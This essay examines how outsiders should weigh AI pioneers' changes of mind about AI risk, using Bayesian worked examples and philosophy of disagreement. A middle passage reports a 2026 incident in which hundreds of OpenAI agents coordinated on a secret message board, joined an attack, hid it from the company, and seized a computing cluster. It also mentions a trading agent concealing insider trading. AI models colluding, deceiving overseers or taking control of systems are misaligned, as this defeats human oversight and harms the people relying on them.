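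The trouble comes from the arguments that researchers don't check closely for flaws. Suppose there are ten studies on each side of a question, four on each side are worthless, and each sound study doubles the odds in favour of its conclusion. A researcher who leans 60% towards one side checks the ten unwelcome studies closely and discards all four bad ones, but reads the welcome studies casually and discards only one of their four. That leaves nine studies against six. If the researcher treats all of these as sound, the odds double three times on balance, and 60% becomes 92%. A second researcher who started at 40% and behaved the same way ends at 8%. They end up this far apart even though both discarded only worthless studies and the sound evidence was evenly balanced.

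Kelly describes a similar effect with explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter credits deterrence and looks no further. An opponent looks for another cause and often finds a plausible one, so for the opponent the fact is weaker evidence of deterrence. This too can be reasonable, because how far a fact supports a theory depends partly on which rival theories a person knows of. Scientists likewise spend more effort on results that conflict with accepted theory than on results that fit it.

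Kelly therefore doesn't call people irrational for reasoning this way without noticing. But he argues that once they learn of the effect, they should become less confident in the beliefs it has favoured, because they know which way their evidence is likely to lean. He compares them to someone who hears about Leopold only from an acquaintance who passes on everything bad and withholds everything good. The listener's low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until they learn that the acquaintance is selective.

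### The builder and the alignment researcher

For a researcher who builds AI and thinks human-level AI is far off, an impressive model is unwelcome evidence. The researcher tests it, finds that it invents facts or fails at simple puzzles, and wonders whether it memorised the answers it got right. Those faults are usually real, and such researchers are better than laypeople at finding them, so expertise can make it easier to discount the evidence. Bengio, too, began by looking for failures in ChatGPT.

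The account fits Bengio's response to Russell less well. Bengio later blamed motivated reasoning for his years of unconcern. Kelly allows that even a wish to reject an argument does no harm if it leads someone to a genuine flaw, but Bengio never claimed to have found one in Russell's argument. He understood the argument and didn't examine it further, which takes less effort than scrutiny and is harder to defend.

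Good behavior from a model is unwelcome evidence for a worried alignment researcher, who may suppose that the model is too weak to do harm or has learned to behave when people are watching. Both explanations are possible, but they come to mind less readily when a model has just misbehaved. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard someone say, more or less, that they would accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort". Under that policy, observations could only raise the estimate of risk, which the averaging rule forbids.

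Changing sides doesn't stop researchers from favoring interpretations that fit their views. After Garriga-Alonso became an optimist, he found an innocent explanation for the experiment in which a trading agent hid its use of inside information. His explanation may be correct, but he had more reason to look for it than a pessimist did.

This asymmetry may help explain why chatbots changed the minds of people whom arguments had not persuaded. An argument about future machines has many premises, and a motivated critic can always look for another weak one. The critic has less room to object when a machine passes a test that he or she set years earlier. Bengio had named his reading test in 2016, so he could not easily decide afterwards that it had never mattered.

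### When failure is hard to interpret

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), the philosopher Kevin Dorst is more forgiving than Kelly. He calls the averaging rule "Reflection" and agrees that standard Bayesian theory requires it, but argues that rational people can break it when evidence is ambiguous. He gives the example of a puzzle that shows a word with missing letters. A player who finds the word knows that the puzzle has a solution, but one who finds nothing can't tell whether there is no solution or they missed it.

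Suppose that half of all such puzzles have a solution, and that the player finds it half the time when it exists. The player then finds a solution a quarter of the time, and their confidence that one exists goes to 100%. After a failure, their confidence should, in strict theory, fall to 33%, which makes the average 50%, as the rule requires. If the player is unsure how much a failure means and their confidence drops only to 45%, the average becomes 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 45%, or about 59%. So before starting, the player can expect to become more confident. Dorst argues that this can still be rational, because each attempt is expected to make the player's beliefs more accurate.

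He applies the idea to selective scrutiny, where finding a flaw is clear evidence and failing to find one is ambiguous. "It makes sense to scrutinize surprising information more than unsurprising information," he told MIT News.

Testing an AI model has the same lopsided structure. A model that explains a joke can explain jokes, but if it fails, a differently worded request might have worked. On Dorst's view, a person might reasonably expect to think more highly of AI after using it for a month, yet not be wrong to wait until then to change their mind. This partly weakens the charge that the change was overdue. But a player who keeps a record will discover that only half the puzzles had solutions, and will learn to lower their confidence more after a failure. AI researchers had a record too, and in it they had repeatedly treated as distant abilities that arrived within a few years.

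### Accepting an argument and feeling its force

The gap Bengio describes between understanding Russell "intellectually" and absorbing what he meant is common. Carlsmith worked on AI risk for years with much the same intellectual understanding. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured burning cities, but for AI he had only a vague idea of tiny robots. He once asked a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered "whirling knives".

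At first he took his own calm as a sign that the arguments might be weak. He stopped trusting it as evidence after he opened a paper in April 2023 about 25 artificial characters living in a simulated town, and immediately felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. A friend had told him months before that such simulations were coming, and he had not doubted it, so his feeling changed even though he learned almost nothing new from the paper.

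The Hugging Face attack had this effect on many people in 2026. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found one another on a secret message board, roughly 700 joined the attack, and none of them alerted the company (Basu, 2026, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*).

After the attack, an employee of an AI safety organisation wrote in a forum post that the risk had felt real for the first time. The writer had read the arguments for years and had found a bleak list of them convincing in 2022, but had done little about it. Later, the writer had laughed at the idea that an AI might try to escape during a laboratory test. The writer had given a p(doom) of 5–15%, but said that this figure had mostly reflected mood. After the attack, the writer expected a serious loss of control unless society responded.

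Some of that change was an ordinary response to new evidence. The writer had thought the idea of an escape from a test was absurd, and then one happened. The writer also learned how little OpenAI had known about its own agents. But in the post, the writer attributes much of the change to how vivid the event was, which broke down a protective disbelief.

In Flourish's *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026), another writer describes being physically shaken on first hearing of the attack in late July, before most of the facts were known. Later reports were worse, including news that one group of agents had taken control of the OpenAI computing cluster it ran on. The fear turned out to be well founded, but that doesn't show it was evidence, because a report that later proved exaggerated might have shaken the writer just as much.

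A likelihood ratio can test this by comparing how likely a feeling is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The feeling is evidence for the claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true. Carlsmith's example is a person with a phobia of flying who is terrified on every plane. The terror is as strong on flights that land safely as on any that might crash, so the ratio is 1 and the passenger should ignore the terror.

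Hinton's astonishment at PaLM does better on this test. He had watched programs fail to understand language for decades without being astonished, so his surprise was a fairly selective signal that this program was different. Fear of extinction has no comparable record, because no one has faced a superintelligent machine, felt afraid, and then found out whether the fear was justified. An expert's gut feeling can therefore be good evidence about what a machine can do but poor evidence about whether it will lead to catastrophe.

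Feeling can still improve a person's beliefs without being evidence itself. Carlsmith mentions Grace's suggestion that people can keep only part of what they know in mind at once, and that their estimates depend on which part. A shock may remind a person of considerations they had accepted but stopped using. It can equally crowd out reassuring ones, so the new estimate needs checking once the shock has worn off.

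How close a danger feels has its clearest effect on what people do. Hinton and Bengio both continued their research for years after they understood the case for concern, and warned the public only once the danger felt close.

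## Can the reversals be explained without the evidence?

The reversals can be only partly explained without the evidence. Hinton's age, his retirement and the sudden demand for his opinion help explain when he went public. They don't explain why he and Bengio changed their minds within months of each other, or why each gave the technical reasons he did. Bengio's later optimism about his own research is easier to explain without the evidence than his alarm in 2023 is.

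A debunking explanation accounts for someone's belief without depending on the belief being true. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* gives the example of a virus that makes its hosts believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. An infected person would believe this whether or not it was true, so they should stop trusting the belief once they learn of the infection.

### What the critics said

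Hinton's critics take some of their material from his own statements. Brown reported that he said he was leaving Google partly because of his age, and he told The New York Times that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash (2023) reports in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* that he also regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

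In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, an interview from the week Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Whittaker called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour" and suggested he had a selfish motive. Whittaker is a former Google employee and president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. As she imagined his reasoning, present harms don't affect a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI startups, but a superintelligent machine would threaten his place among the most powerful people in the world.

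Her main complaint was that Hinton had been silent when it mattered. She had organised Google staff against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones, and left in 2019. She says Google forced her out, while the company says she chose to go. In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru had set conditions for staying, and that Google rejected them and accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, announced two months later that Google had fired her, according to Fortune (2021).

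Whittaker said she had not seen Hinton support any of them. After leaving Google, Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Rolling Stone India contrasted Gebru's treatment with the front-page coverage Hinton received. The Daily Dot quoted a post in which Whittaker wrote, "I'm not arguing w the fact that AI poses risks," and objected instead to a pattern in which women had raised the alarm years earlier.

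This is a fair criticism of how Hinton treated his colleagues, and of whose warnings the press takes seriously. It is a weaker reason to doubt what he said about takeover. In 2020 he still thought machines that could outthink people were a long way off, so nobody should have expected him to campaign about them. But his silence suggests that he would not take professional risks over the harms other people were describing, which matters when judging how much he gave up to make his own warning.

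### Timing, direction and content

To explain the reversals without the evidence, a motive should predict when Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, in which direction, and exactly what they came to believe.

Hinton's departure from Google better explains when he began to campaign than when he changed his mind. In March 2023, while still at Google, he told CBS that computers might soon have ideas for improving themselves and said, "We have to think hard about how you control that." He had told The New Yorker about his doubts in 2015, two years after joining the company. His job may well have held him back, though. He didn't sign the March letter asking for a pause, but when he left he said that companies should not scale up AI further until they knew whether they could control it.

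However, leaving a company doesn't make people alarmed. TechSpot reported that LeCun dismissed fears of an AI apocalypse while he was at Meta, and Axios found him just as dismissive in May 2026, after he had left. Bengio changed his mind without leaving his university.

Age doesn't explain the reversals any better. If growing old leads a researcher to reconsider his life's work between 70 and 80, the chance that this happens in the six months after ChatGPT's release is one in 20. Bengio, who changed his mind in the same months, was 59 at most and not close to retirement. Age also doesn't predict the direction of the change, because an old man looking back might just as easily decide that his work had done good.

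Regret has the order of events wrong. Someone who regrets building a technology because it is dangerous must already think it is dangerous.

A desire for attention is a more serious rival explanation, because ChatGPT brought AI pioneers an audience and new evidence about AI at the same time, so either could explain a change in early 2023. People who want attention also have a reason to sound alarmed, since warnings spread further than reassurance, though LeCun has had plenty of coverage for calling the fears nonsense. Hinton could have impressed the same audience by promising that his invention would cure diseases, without blaming himself for anything.

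The wish for attention or forgiveness explains least about the content of the new beliefs, since someone with those motives would not need a theory about analog chips. Clever people can find technical reasons for what they already want to say, but Hinton and Bengio could not have invented theirs afterwards to justify a warning. Hinton's paper on learning in brain-like hardware came out in December 2022, before he sounded the alarm, and Bengio had set his test for language understanding in 2016.

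Whittaker offered another, better explanation. She said that when a program appears to listen and respond, people fall into "a kind of trance" and start to believe that someone is there, much as children frighten themselves with ghost stories. Like a similar explanation from LeCun, this fits the timing and direction of the reversals and Hinton's astonishment at PaLM, but it doesn't account for his argument about copies of a model that share what they learn.

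Bengio's later optimism is easier to explain without the evidence. By the time Fortune (2026) called his shift "striking", he was leading LawZero. The founder of a research organisation needs donors and staff, and has to believe the project can succeed. From his new role alone, one could therefore have predicted roughly when he would become hopeful, and even which design he would be hopeful about. His theoretical results may still be sound, but people with no stake in LawZero need to check them.

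### Students and colleagues

Social influence is another possible cause. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, was chief scientist at OpenAI when it released ChatGPT, and could have told Hinton how quickly large models were improving. Hinton credited PaLM and his own work on mortal computation with changing his mind. Even if Sutskever helped persuade him, that influence would be suspect only if it worked through loyalty or pressure, because hearing about a result from someone who worked on it is an ordinary way to get evidence.

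Hinton influenced Bengio, but only after Bengio had started to change his mind. Bengio took Hinton's argument about shared learning from a Cambridge talk in May 2023, two months after Bengio signed the pause letter. Bengio's student David Krueger had reportedly interested him in AI safety by 2017, yet a year later Bengio was still dismissing superintelligence. His students' arguments probably helped him make sense of ChatGPT, but they had not been enough to change his mind on their own.

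Shared influence does make two converts worth less than two independent witnesses, even if everyone involved was reasoning well.

### Motives for optimism

Motives are just as easy to find for the alignment researchers who became more hopeful. As Bengio implied in his open letter, a researcher who thinks alignment is going well can take a salary from an AI company with a clear conscience.

Employment doesn't predict these researchers' views very well, though. Shah was already optimistic in 2019, when he was a doctoral student. Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic, but Hubinger is much less reassured by current models than Leike is. Turner had set out his argument about reward in 2022, two years before he disowned his theorem as an argument for risk. He had also supported tests for scheming all along, so his warning about deceptive AI on leaving Google DeepMind doesn't necessarily mean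 that the job had kept him optimistic.

A second possible explanation is that the researchers became more optimistic because they distanced themselves from a community that rewards pessimism. LeCun, who has accused people in AI safety of pushing an agenda, thinks such a community exists. If leaving it made people optimistic, those who stayed should have remained pessimistic. But Chan says the views of the Bay Area's AI risk community shifted much as his did. He may have been following his colleagues, but that would not explain why their views changed.

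Fatigue is the hardest motive to test. People who have expected a catastrophe for years might welcome a reason to stop, and Garriga-Alonso concluded that others could turn to different problems. But Yudkowsky grew more pessimistic over two decades of failure, so exhaustion can evidently lead to despair as well as relief. Fatigue also doesn't predict anything as specific as Turner's objection to counting arguments.

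### When does a cause discredit a belief?

All beliefs have causes, and many of those causes are also good reasons. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) opens with White's belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. White remembers that the baby is called Owen, and this memory both explains and justifies his belief.

A belief's cause is troubling when it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford's students tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") and statements whose truth depends on facts about the world, while Harvard's students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen realised that he probably accepted the distinction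 because he had gone to Oxford, and that this was no reason to think it sound.

One response is that Cohen should ignore this, because if his arguments are good, he was lucky to study where people taught them. Vavova objects that the same reply would let a person keep a belief after learning that a hypnotist had planted it.

White argues that the real worry is disagreement with other intelligent people who looked at the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion, or with people who might easily have existed and would have done so. Vavova thinks this misses cases in which nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would still have reason to doubt what they had been taught. In her view, disagreement and irrelevant causes are both worrying only when they are evidence of error.

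She illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video, reads some data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and finds it convincing. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants saw hidden cues that made them read the data that way, but won't say whether she was one of them.

Suppose that people who saw no cues judge such data correctly 90% of the time and people who saw them do so 50% of the time. Her confidence should then be

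0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

If only 30% of the participants had seen the cues, her confidence should be 78%. She can't restore it by arguing that the data really was convincing and that she must therefore have been in the half who didn't see the cues, because that argument relies on the judgment now in doubt.

Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason" to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason is one that doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. White had worried that any demand for independent support leads to doubting everything, since nobody can prove that their own mind is reliable without relying on it. Vavova avoids this by requiring people to revise only when they have a positive reason to suspect an error, and not merely because they lack proof that they are reliable.

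On her account, Cohen should worry if he thinks the two schools were equally good, because one of them must be misleading its students and it could be his. He could relax if he learned, say, that Harvard's leading philosopher was so charismatic that students believed anything he told them.

By this standard, Hinton's age and wealth do little to discredit his warning. They would discredit it only if there were good reason to think that rich, retired engineers tend to overestimate neural networks. The trance is a stronger reason to doubt it, because people sometimes think chatbots understand more than they do.

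Ballantyne (2015) adds in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that a critic must also consider whether anything counteracts the bias. It is reasonable to discount a father's belief that his son won a music contest, but less reasonable if the father is a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. Hinton's decades of watching programs fail at language may have made him harder to impress.

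Ballantyne also reviews research showing that people notice bias much more easily in others than in themselves. Looking inward doesn't help, because biased thinking feels like any other thinking. He compares this to a pilot at high altitude, who needs an instrument to tell her whether her brain is short of oxygen because she may not notice it herself. LeCun and Whittaker both attribute Hinton's fear to psychology, and both have held their own views for years. Bengio at least acknowledged his own bias, writing in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking.

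### The old views had motives too

Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, describes a billionaire who has studied economic policy and sincerely concluded that income tax is theft. His arguments are sophisticated and could be right, but the conclusion suits him so well that his interests may have influenced his thinking. A belief like this can be convenient because the person would benefit if it were true, or because it is comfortable to hold. Often it spares them a painful choice.

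The builders' old belief that dangerous AI was decades away was convenient for them. If it was true, their work was harmless for the time being, and while they believed it they never had to choose between research they loved and other people's safety. Their motive for believing it was stronger than any that critics have found behind the warnings of 2023, and it lasted longer, since it covered whole careers.

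A critic who rejects Hinton's warning because of his motives should therefore give even less weight to his earlier lack of concern, and to that of AI developers who still have a stake in the technology. Rejecting both the warning and the lack of concern wouldn't show whether AI is safe or dangerous. An outsider would still have the arguments, but fewer experts to rely on.

### Testimony against interest

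Motives can also count in a speaker's favour. The case for giving Hinton and Bengio extra trust has four steps:

1. People are reluctant to believe or say things that damage their own interests.
2. Someone who does so anyway has probably met unusually strong reasons.
3. Hinton and Bengio had an interest in their life's work being safe.
4. Their warnings therefore deserve more trust than the same warnings from people with nothing to lose.

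How much a warning tells us about the evidence could depend heavily on the speaker's career incentives. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of AI builders with strong evidence of danger speak out, and 1% of those without such evidence do. A builder's warning is then 30 times more likely if the evidence is strong. Among people whose careers depend on AI being dangerous, perhaps 90% would warn with strong evidence and 60% without it, so their warnings are only 1.5 times more likely if the evidence is strong.

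Bengio's essay supports the third step. He writes that it is "painful" to think he may have contributed to something greatly destructive, and that some days he wishes he could brush such thoughts away.

The objection is that researchers' incentives change. By May 2023 Hinton had money, a secure reputation and no employer to offend. He told CNN that "it's easier to voice your concerns if you leave the company first", and Whittaker replied that this was true "if personal ease is your metric". A warning that AI could end humanity also makes its inventors more important, and a pioneer who changes position gains a new public role. If these rewards meant that 10% of builders would warn without strong evidence, rather than 1%, the ratio would fall from 30 to 3.

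Rewards can't fully explain the reversals, partly because they came afterward. Bengio began to question his work in early 2023, more than two years before he launched LawZero, and could hardly have foreseen what it would become. Other pioneers could have had the same rewards. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and would have been an equally newsworthy convert, but he didn't change his mind. The prospect of a new role can't be enough to change a person's mind, although it may make it easier to keep the new view.

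This reply restores some of the extra trust, more for Bengio than for Hinton, who waited to speak out until he had little to lose. Turner also deserves some, because he rejected the use of a theorem he had spent thousands of hours on.

But speaking against one's interest is mainly a sign of sincerity. A confession in court is persuasive partly because the defendant also knows what he did. Hinton has similar firsthand knowledge of how neural networks came to outperform his expectations, and Turner knows what his theorem assumes. Neither has such knowledge of whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

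## How much should a reversal move an outsider?

When one pioneer becomes concerned about AI, an outsider should raise their estimate of the risk modestly, for instance from 10% to 18%. Further reversals should add less than independent ones would, because Hinton and Bengio reacted to the same AI systems. An outsider who can follow a pioneer's arguments should rely mostly on them and treat the reversal as a good reason to examine them.

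### A worked example

Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI will escape human control unless people change course, or "the risk is serious" for short. The outsider then hears that a pioneer has turned from calm to concern. Bayes' rule requires a guess at how probable that news was in each case, say 0.30 if the risk is serious and 0.15 if it isn't. These inputs, like all the others in this example, are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.15, or 2, so the odds double:

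(1 / 9) × 2 = 2 / 9

Odds of 2 to 9 are a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

The 0.15 allows for pioneers who become alarmed for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as overrating a fluent chatbot. Only the ratio between the two inputs matters, so if reversals were ten times rarer, with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.015, the outsider would still end up at 18%. A very surprising reversal can therefore be weak evidence. The ratio of 2 here is lower than the ratios of 3 and 30 in the earlier example about testimony against interest because those compared builders who had strong evidence of danger with builders who didn't, and strong evidence can still mislead.

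A second, independent reversal doubles the odds again, to 4 to 9, or 31%. If a third pioneer then considers the matter and keeps their view, as LeCun did, the probability falls to about 27%. The outsider had given that outcome a probability of 0.70 if the risk is serious and 0.85 if it isn't, a ratio of about 0.82. It moves the outsider less than a reversal does because they expected most pioneers to keep their views whether or not the risk is serious.

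But there are more than three pioneers. If ten people had comparable standing and only two changed their minds, the outsider would have to multiply the odds by 0.82 for each of the eight who didn't, and the probability would fall to just under 9%, slightly below where it started. On these inputs, about three of the ten should change their minds if the risk is serious and one or two if it isn't, so two is an ambiguous result.

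### One witness or two?

The step from 18% to 31% assumed that the second reversal was independent of the first, meaning that if the outsider already knew whether the risk was serious, one pioneer's reversal wouldn't help them predict the other's. If the second pioneer simply follows the first, he will change his mind whether or not the risk is serious, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 18%.

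Hinton and Bengio fall between these extremes. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, Hinton dated his acute awareness of the existential threat to "the beginning of 2023". Bengio had begun to change his mind before Hinton's public warning, so he wasn't copying it. But both men were reacting to a few similar language models. If fluent language makes a machine seem more intelligent than it is, it could have misled them both.

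Suppose that once one pioneer has changed his mind, each of the others has a 0.60 chance of doing so if the risk is serious and a 0.45 chance if it isn't. Bengio's reversal then has a likelihood ratio of 1.33, which raises the outsider's probability from 18% to 23%. LeCun's unchanged view becomes stronger evidence, because pioneers who react to the same machines tend to change their minds together, so one who doesn't is more surprising. His ratio is 0.40/0.55, or 0.73, which brings the probability back to about 18%. On these inputs, the three laureates together move the outsider about as much as one reversal would.

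Bengio's independence from Hinton also depends on the claim. He had his own reasons for expecting human-level AI soon, based on his research into deliberate reasoning, so his view on that point is partly independent evidence. But he relied on Hinton's argument about copies for the step from human-level to superhuman AI, so an outsider who counts both men as authorities on that step is counting one argument twice.

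### Reversals towards optimism

If a builder's alarm is evidence of danger, an alignment researcher's growing optimism is evidence of safety. Suppose such a researcher becomes more optimistic with probability 0.15 if the risk is serious and 0.30 if it isn't, the reverse of the builders' figures. Going back to the simpler assumption that everyone is independent, the outsider's estimate changes as follows:

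| What the outsider learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 10% |
| A builder becomes concerned | 2 | 18% |
| Another builder becomes concerned | 2 | 31% |
| A third builder stays calm | 0.82 | 27% |
| An alignment researcher becomes optimistic | 0.5 | 15% |
| Another alignment researcher becomes optimistic | 0.5 | 8% |
| A third alignment researcher stays worried | 1.21 | 10% |

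The estimate returns to exactly 10% because the inputs were chosen to mirror each other. The choice of whom to count matters more. Somebody who heard only about the builders would stop at 27%, while somebody who heard only about the alignment researchers would go from 10% to about 3%, a ninefold difference.

That choice is easy to make badly. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects warnings from prominent researchers. One of them, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His reversal is larger than most of those discussed so far, and it went against the trend towards optimism among alignment researchers. But everyone quoted on the page had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the page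 includes no one who had stayed calm.

The table also treats every reversal as evidence about a single claim. Suppose the outsider's 10% comes from a 25% chance that superhuman AI arrives soon and a 40% chance that people lose control of it if it does. Hinton's and Bengio's reversals were mainly about timelines. Two independent likelihood ratios of 2 raise the 25% to 57% and the total to 23%, well short of 31%. Shorter timelines alone can't push the total above 40%, however many builders adopt them. Turner's and Chan's optimism was about control, so two ratios of 0.5 lower the 40% to 14%. Combined with the 57%, that brings the total to about 8%.

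Some outsiders can't get this far because they don't know which group to trust. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is by a well-read blogger with this problem. He thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AI beyond human control would want to eliminate humanity. He is more optimistic about alignment than most specialists, and suspects that this is because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws. Yet he doesn't move towards the specialists, because ordinary AI experts and common sense are on the other side and he gives both sides about equal weight, which makes the combined ratio about 1 for him.

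### When the reasons are public

A friend looks at a thermometer and reports that it is below freezing. Once you have read the thermometer yourself, your friend's report adds nothing. Statisticians say that the reading "screens off" the report. If *R* is the pioneer's reasons, *A* is the fact that the pioneer accepted them, and *H* is the claim that the risk is serious, then *R* screens off *A* when

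P(*A* | *R*, *H*) = P(*A* | *R*, not *H*)

The likelihood ratio for the acceptance is then 1, so the acceptance itself should not move an outsider. An outsider who understands the reasons may still change their mind a great deal because of them.

Hinton's argument about copies is a good candidate for screening off, because anyone who can follow the averaging of gradients can check it. After checking it, an outsider might think that a pioneer familiar with the argument would reverse position with probability 0.50 if the risk is serious and 0.40 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for Hinton's reversal would then fall from 2 to 1.25, and the reversal by itself would raise the outsider's probability that the risk is serious from 10% to only 12%.

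Participants in an October 2024 forum discussion, *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, reached a similar view after Hinton won the Nobel Prize. Neither Hinton's opinion nor LeCun's had changed the original poster's mind much. One commenter called Hinton's worry a clear signal to outsiders that the concern was credible, but of little use to anyone who already understood the problem well. Another thought it was evidence that worrying about AI "isn't silly". This is a weaker claim than that the worry is correct, because Hinton's concern is enough to show that some serious experts are worried, but they could all be wrong about the danger, however many they are.

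A reversal may still be evidence for an outsider even after the researcher's reasons are public. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that Hinton might have seen unreleased models at Google. That was worth considering in 2023, but anyone can now use far more capable models than Google had then. An outsider may also miss a flaw in an argument, so the approval of someone better at finding flaws still counts for something.

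The most valuable thing left is probably the researcher's skill in judging how far a method will go. Researchers acquire this skill by watching many methods succeed or stall. They can't fully put it into words, so others can't check it as they would an argument and can judge it only by the researcher's record. Hinton, for example, correctly bet on neural networks when few others did.

One great success can be luck, though. If 20 researchers each spent their careers on a different unpopular method, and each method had a 5% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them would succeed and seem to have foreseen it. Hinton deserves more credit than that comparison gives him, because he did much of the work that made his method succeed. But his forecast about radiologists was better about the technology than about the jobs, which shows the limits of his skill. So his remaining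 authority is mostly on what AI will be able to do, and very little on whether people could control it.

### The earlier self and the later self

Taken alone, a researcher's long experience supports the old view nearly as well as the new one, though outsiders often cite it as a reason to believe the new one. Bengio had been doing research for 32 years when he dismissed superintelligence as science fiction in 2018, and for 37 when he warned about it. An outsider who judged only by experience would therefore give the two views nearly equal weight and end up roughly where they started.

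*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) offers a way to choose between them. Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, begins with disagreements between two people. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you think you are equally good at it. Whenever you disagree about who won, you are 70% confident that you are right. After enough disagreements, you will be almost certain that you are the better judge, even though you never learned who won any of the races. Elga considers this absurd. He concludes that when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had before thinking the question through. If you thought your friend just as likely to be right, it should be 50%.

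He then applies the rule to a person who has reconsidered an old opinion. The person should set aside both the old conclusion and the recent rethinking, and ask whether they would expect the earlier or later self to be right in a disagreement of this kind. They can't assume the later self is right just because it came later. A researcher who changed sides five times and trusted the latest self each time would conclude that their judgment kept improving, which is the same mistake as in the horse races.

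The later self deserves more trust if it has more evidence and its judgment hasn't declined. Elga's model is a weather forecaster. You defer to her because she has more information than you and responds to it well, but you stop deferring if she is drunk. If her judgment is sound but you know something she doesn't, you should believe what she would believe if she knew it too:

P(*H* | her probabilities are P′) = P′(*H* | *X*)

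Here *X* is your extra information. For a person looking ahead to a later self, *X* is whatever they will have forgotten by then. Someone who had sushi for breakfast should stay confident of it today, even if they expect to forget it within a year. Someone who expects to be drunk at midnight and sure they can drive shouldn't adopt that midnight opinion at all.

On timelines, Hinton and Bengio pass this test fairly well. By 2023 both had seen new language models, and both remembered why they had once thought human-level AI was far off. Nobody has offered good evidence that their judgment had declined, apart from the suggestion that they were fooled by fluent machines. On control, ChatGPT provided little evidence and Hinton's earlier and later views mostly agreed, so there is much less reason to favor the later view.

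Elga also counts a clear mistake in the old reasoning as grounds for discounting the earlier self. Turner has a strong case here, because anyone can check whether a theorem about optimal policies applies to trained networks. Bengio's case is harder to assess, because the claim that his earlier self reasoned from motive comes from his later self, who is a party to the disagreement. His old statements about language are better grounds for discounting the earlier Bengio, since ChatGPT contradicted them whatever his motives were.

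Elga thinks people have reason to respect their earlier selves after an ordinary change of mind, because the two selves still agree about most related questions. But after an abrupt change, such as a religious revelation or a scientific revolution, they agree on so little that each may regard the other as "not to be trusted". Yudkowsky's early conversion, which overturned the purpose of his own institute, comes closest to this among the cases here. An outsider can't learn much from such a convert's contempt for the old view, because the earlier self would have been just as dismissive of the new one.

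Elga says that if a forecaster you trust predicts a rain of eggplants, you should conclude that she is crazy. Someone who finds an AI takeover equally absurd might conclude the same about Hinton. But Hinton already had doubts about whether AI could be controlled in 2015, when nobody thought he had lost his judgment.

Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, objects that in Elga's framework a person's final opinion can depend on the order in which they learn things. An outsider can avoid this problem by fixing likelihood ratios in advance, since multiplying them gives the same result in any order. In practice, people who hear the worried experts first may decide that those experts are the competent ones and give less weight to everyone they hear afterwards.

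### Hinton's two figures

In 2024 Hinton gave two estimates of the existential threat in consecutive sentences. He was answering questions at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which posted the recording on YouTube on 27 June. About 38 minutes in, he said he thinks the risk is more than 50% but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He then gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

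Hinton gave both figures, but people usually repeat only one. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes his figure of more than 50% and leaves out the adjustment. News reports such as Constantin's, from October 2026, give 10 to 20% without mentioning the higher figure. BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), published two weeks before METR's recording, adds to the confusion because its number is the chance of machines outsmarting people, which they could do without killing anyone.

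Hinton explained the adjustment again in the 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He considered both LeCun's confidence and Yudkowsky's certainty of disaster extreme and placed his own estimate of 10 to 20% between them, but called it "just gut".

Adjusting for colleagues' opinions is reasonable, and close to what Elga recommends for people who regard one another as equals. The trouble starts when an outsider takes the adjusted figure and averages it with the same colleagues' estimates. Suppose that Hinton's own estimate is 50% and that three colleagues say 1%, 5% and 8%. If he gives all four equal weight, he will report

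(50% + 1% + 5% + 8%) / 4 = 16%

An outsider who wants a balanced view then averages Hinton's 16% with the three colleagues:

(16% + 1% + 5% + 8%) / 4 = 7.5%

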